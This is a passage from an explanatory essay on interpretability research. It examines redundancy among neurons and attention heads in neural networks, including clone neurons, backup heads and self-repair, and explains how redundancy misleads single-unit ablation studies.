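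To recover the teacher, Martinelli and colleagues trained several students and clustered all their hidden neurons by input weights. Neurons that copy the teacher recur across students, while the cancelling groups differ between students. The researchers therefore discarded small or poorly aligned clusters and kept one neuron for each remaining cluster. The recovered layers were less than 10% larger than the teacher's.

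Neurons can form a useful group without being active together. With ReLU, *z* = ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*), so two neurons with opposite input weights can together pass on a signal unchanged even though they are never active at the same time. A method that groups neurons by correlated activity would miss this pair.

This is the best case for the proposal, but it relies on students that copy a smaller network almost perfectly. A language model learns from text and has no smaller teacher to copy. Singh and Sajjad also found few strongly correlated pairs of neurons in Llama-2-7B, which suggests that near-duplicate neurons are rare in at least some language models.

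### Wide layers that repeat themselves

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, report something closer to linear dependence. They found that when the last hidden layer of an image classifier is wide enough, its neurons tend to split into groups that carry the same information and differ only by independent noise.

To test this, they kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, set the rest to zero, and measured the error without retraining. They drew 500 subsets of each size. The layer had 512 neurons in the networks for CIFAR-10 and for telling odd from even MNIST digits, and 1,024 in those for CIFAR-100.

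If neurons are independent noisy measurements of the same features, using four times as many should halve the noise. Doimo and colleagues averaged 20 networks to estimate the lowest error that increasing width could achieve. Above a certain subset size, the gap between a subset's error and this estimate did shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons. They call a subset at least this large a clone. The minimum size was about 50 neurons for MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

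The square-root pattern could have other causes, so they also tried to predict the whole layer's activity from a subset of its neurons with a linear formula. Clones predicted nearly all the variance, and the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between neurons, as independent noise would be. However, neurons whose activity varies little have little effect on this test, so a clone might still lack a feature that rarely appears.

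This is good evidence of redundancy, but the word "groups" is misleading. Doimo and colleagues picked the neurons at random, and subsets of the same size behaved alike. We could divide the 512 neurons of the CIFAR-10 network into five clones in an enormous number of ways, with no reason to prefer one. Each clone also does the job of the whole layer rather than a separate part of it, so the clones are more like random samples from a population than modules. A researcher could still save work by studying 100 neurons instead of 512, but the grouping wouldn't help explain those 100.

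In the experiments, clones also appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and until it made no mistakes on its training images. On CIFAR-10, the full network reached that point after about 160 passes through the data, and its clones reached it over the next 20. A ResNet50 with four times the usual width still misclassified about 8% of its ImageNet training images and showed none of the signs of clones. Large language models don't predict their training text perfectly either, so we shouldn't assume that their layers contain clones.

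### Neurons that vote across layers

The six neurons in the "an" group are in different layers, but they all push the prediction the same way. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the group, and the results show how far the neurons can replace one another. The table gives averages over 100 prompts, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers turned off.

| Neurons removed from the six | Average KL divergence |
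|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Even the strongest neuron, in layer 14, is replaceable, because the neurons in layers 5 and 12 together give a divergence of about 0.2 without it.

The neurons may not actually be redundant, though, because the same pattern can arise when each one makes a separate contribution. Suppose words starting with a vowel score 4 points below the alternatives without the six neurons, and each neuron adds 2 points. With all six, these words lead by 8 points and have a probability of 0.9997. Removing one neuron lowers the probability to 0.998, removing three lowers it to 0.88, and removing all six lowers it to 0.02. Each neuron adds the same amount to the score, but removing just one barely changes the probability because it was already close to 1.

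In either case, one explanation covers the whole group, as the proposal requires. But this isn't true of every community Shilov and colleagues found. In the earlier copying group, one neuron is critical and the other six can't replace it. The researchers expect that some communities repeatedly reinforce one or two directions, while others are circuits whose neurons carry out successive steps. Only the first kind would be redundant, and finding out which kind a group is requires testing subsets of its neurons.

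*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports an extreme case, found by removing every subset of four critical neurons in two small Llama models. Removing up to three of them did only mild damage. Removing all four increased perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by a factor of up to a million, an effect that a search limited to groups of three would have missed.

### Different neurons, same answer

Yavuz (2026) asked how much of a group is needed to change a model's answer in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, starting from an example in Cammarata's essay. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing an 18-neuron "Lion King" group changes the answer to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers doesn't have this effect. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether other neurons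 would work too.

Yavuz studied this in three smaller models, using new groups of 12 neurons. The questions needed two steps. For example, to answer who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on a question about the first step only ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of the 12 neurons into the run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the first-step answer, such as "Simba", above the correct one. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did this.

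Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it:

| Model | Cases where the full group changed the answer | Cases with two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

The two subsets don't necessarily hold copies of the same information. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 points and each of four neurons can reduce that lead by 2. Any two neurons can change the answer, so the four can be split into two pairs that are each sufficient. If the lead is 5 points and the neurons are just as alike as before, changing the answer takes three neurons, and four neurons can't supply two separate trios.

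Two of Yavuz's results fit this explanation. The sum of the single neurons' effects, with some scaling, accounted for 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original lead was small, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was large. Yavuz chose the cut-off between small and large after seeing some of the data, so the second result is only suggestive.

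The groups were at least partly specific to their question, since the same neurons had little effect on other questions, even with activations from the matching first step. However, copying in activations from an unrelated question typically removed 85–92% of the correct answer's lead, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the correct answer rather than supplying "Simba".

These are small experiments. Each model had at most 11 suitable questions, and the largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz considered only subsets drawn from 12 neurons chosen in advance, so neurons outside the 12 might also be able to change the answer.

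### Backups and self-repair

Some parts of a network seem to matter only after another part is gone. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another increased its effect and made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this kind of self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary training text, although it was imperfect and noisy.

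The best-known case is in GPT-2-small, which predicts "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute much to this prediction. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three changes the original 2.57 lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

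To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove each remaining head twice, first from the intact model and then from a model that has already lost the three main heads. They rank heads by how much the effect of removing them grows. A randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they use only the intact model (guessing would give 50%). The figure falls to about 40% when they start by removing a different set of three heads that does similar damage, so the method finds backups for the main heads in particular, but a researcher has to know the main heads already.

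*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that these components are counterweights, which oppose another component all the time, in proportion to its signal, rather than switching on when it is removed. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron adds 1 minus 0.6 times that signal. The later neuron then contributes −2, and the total is 3. If we remove the first component, the later neuron contributes +1, so the total falls by only 2 instead of 5. The neuron appears to have switched on to compensate, although it followed the same rule throughout.

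They tested this in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of the response's range. In GPT-2-small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

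There is good evidence that a fixed rule can look like a repair, but most of it comes from one task and from components chosen because their weights favour or suppress words about truth. If Ahmad and colleagues are right more generally, researchers should be able to find backups by slightly strengthening or weakening a signal, without removing anything.

Backup heads fit poorly into a single module with the main heads. In the intact model they either do little or work against the main heads, so a description of the main heads would be wrong for them. They do belong in the same group when the goal is to remove an ability, because the ability may survive if the backups remain.

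### How redundancy misleads ablation

Ablating neurons one at a time usually understates the importance of redundant neurons, and it can overstate the importance of copies that cancel out. In large models, one neuron's effect may also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examined a model with 250,880 MLP neurons. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss on the model's written reasoning by about a quarter of the smallest effect the measurement could detect. Rankings of single neurons scored on two halves of the data barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06).

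They then removed 50 groups of 100 neurons. Removing the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of cases, but the sum of the 100 separate effects was negative for all 50 groups. Some of this mismatch may come from accumulated rounding errors, since each separate effect was below the detection limit. Either way, nobody could have used the single-neuron ablations to predict the effect of removing a group.

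The remedy is to ablate neurons in groups, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs alone. The grouping methods described earlier are useful in practice, even if their groups are imperfect, because they suggest which combinations to test.

Another remedy is to ablate a direction instead of a set of neurons. If *v* is a direction of length 1 and *x* is a layer's output, we replace *x* with *x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.1 along *v*. Ablating one neuron leaves 0.9 of the signal, but ablating the direction removes the whole signal, even if we don't know which neurons produced it.

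Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared disabling a single unit with removing a direction in a language model with 125 million parameters and an unusual kind of MLP block. One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words such as "the" from content words. Disabling it changed the loss by less than 0.001. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction, and removing a direction related to sentence boundaries did 228 times as much. A random direction is a weak baseline because the layer may hardly use it, but the contrast with the single unit is still large enough to support Oskin's advice to ablate directions in a redundant network. However, ablating a direction also removes any signals it carries from unrelated neurons.

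Räuker and colleagues describe one way to score individual neurons, the Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing a neuron over many combinations of other ablations. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing one has no effect while the other is present, but has an effect of 1 when the other is already gone. The Shapley value averages these effects and gives each neuron 0.5, whereas removing each neuron alone gives both a score of zero. An exact calculation requires testing every subset of neurons, which is easy for six neurons but impossible for 100, so researchers have to estimate the value for large groups from a sample of subsets. Räuker and colleagues also warn that Shapley values are of limited use as causal explanations.

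Ablating the right group still isn't enough if the replacement value is misleading. Yavuz shows this with another experiment, in which Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The 12 selected neurons' effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered the lead by 24%. By the usual standards, this looks like a group that helps the model recall capitals.

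But when Yavuz gave the neurons their values from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The neurons' activity was nearly constant, with a usual size of about 2.5 and a typical deviation from its average of 0.12. Setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the model relies on, not information about Paris or Stockholm. The comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal this, because the random neurons didn't supply such a signal. A test of whether neurons carry particular content should therefore include a control that replaces their activations with those from other inputs.

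Some groups of neurons do more than supply a constant signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with setting them to their average activation, across several models and tasks. The neurons found by one circuit-finding method scored 0.49 for necessity under both kinds of ablation. Those found by another scored 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. If the neurons had only supplied constant signals, replacing them with their averages should have done almost no damage.

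### Is the module the analyst's choice?

If many different groups can do the same job, the module a researcher reports is partly the researcher's choice. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks of a language model that both performed the "Mary and John" task perfectly but overlapped by only 4.1%. Yavuz found that whether a group looked unique depended on the threshold for an effect, the model's confidence and the 12 neurons selected at the start.

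Some tasks have fewer alternative circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search of four models for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. After removing the circuit from each model, the researchers repeated the search and found no strong, compact replacement. A replacement might still exist but involve many more connections or require a different search method to find.

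When several groups of neurons can do the same job, the objection applies mainly to picking out a smallest one. In the example with *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, any two neurons can replace all three, so choosing a pair is arbitrary, but choosing the full set isn't. Similarly, several pairs from the "an" group nearly preserve the prediction, and they all come from the same six neurons. A researcher can avoid much of the arbitrariness by describing the whole set and reporting how its subsets behave. Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of all the subsets that can change the answer, along with the model's original lead.

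This reply works less well when the full set has no clear boundary. The "an" group has six neurons in these layers partly because of the settings Shilov and colleagues used to build and divide their graph, and the redundancy Doimo and colleagues found runs through a whole layer. In such cases the analyst does choose which neurons to include. That is harmless if other reasonable choices lead to the same predictions, as they did for random subsets of Doimo and colleagues' wide layers. Researchers can check this by repeating an analysis with different thresholds and candidate neurons.
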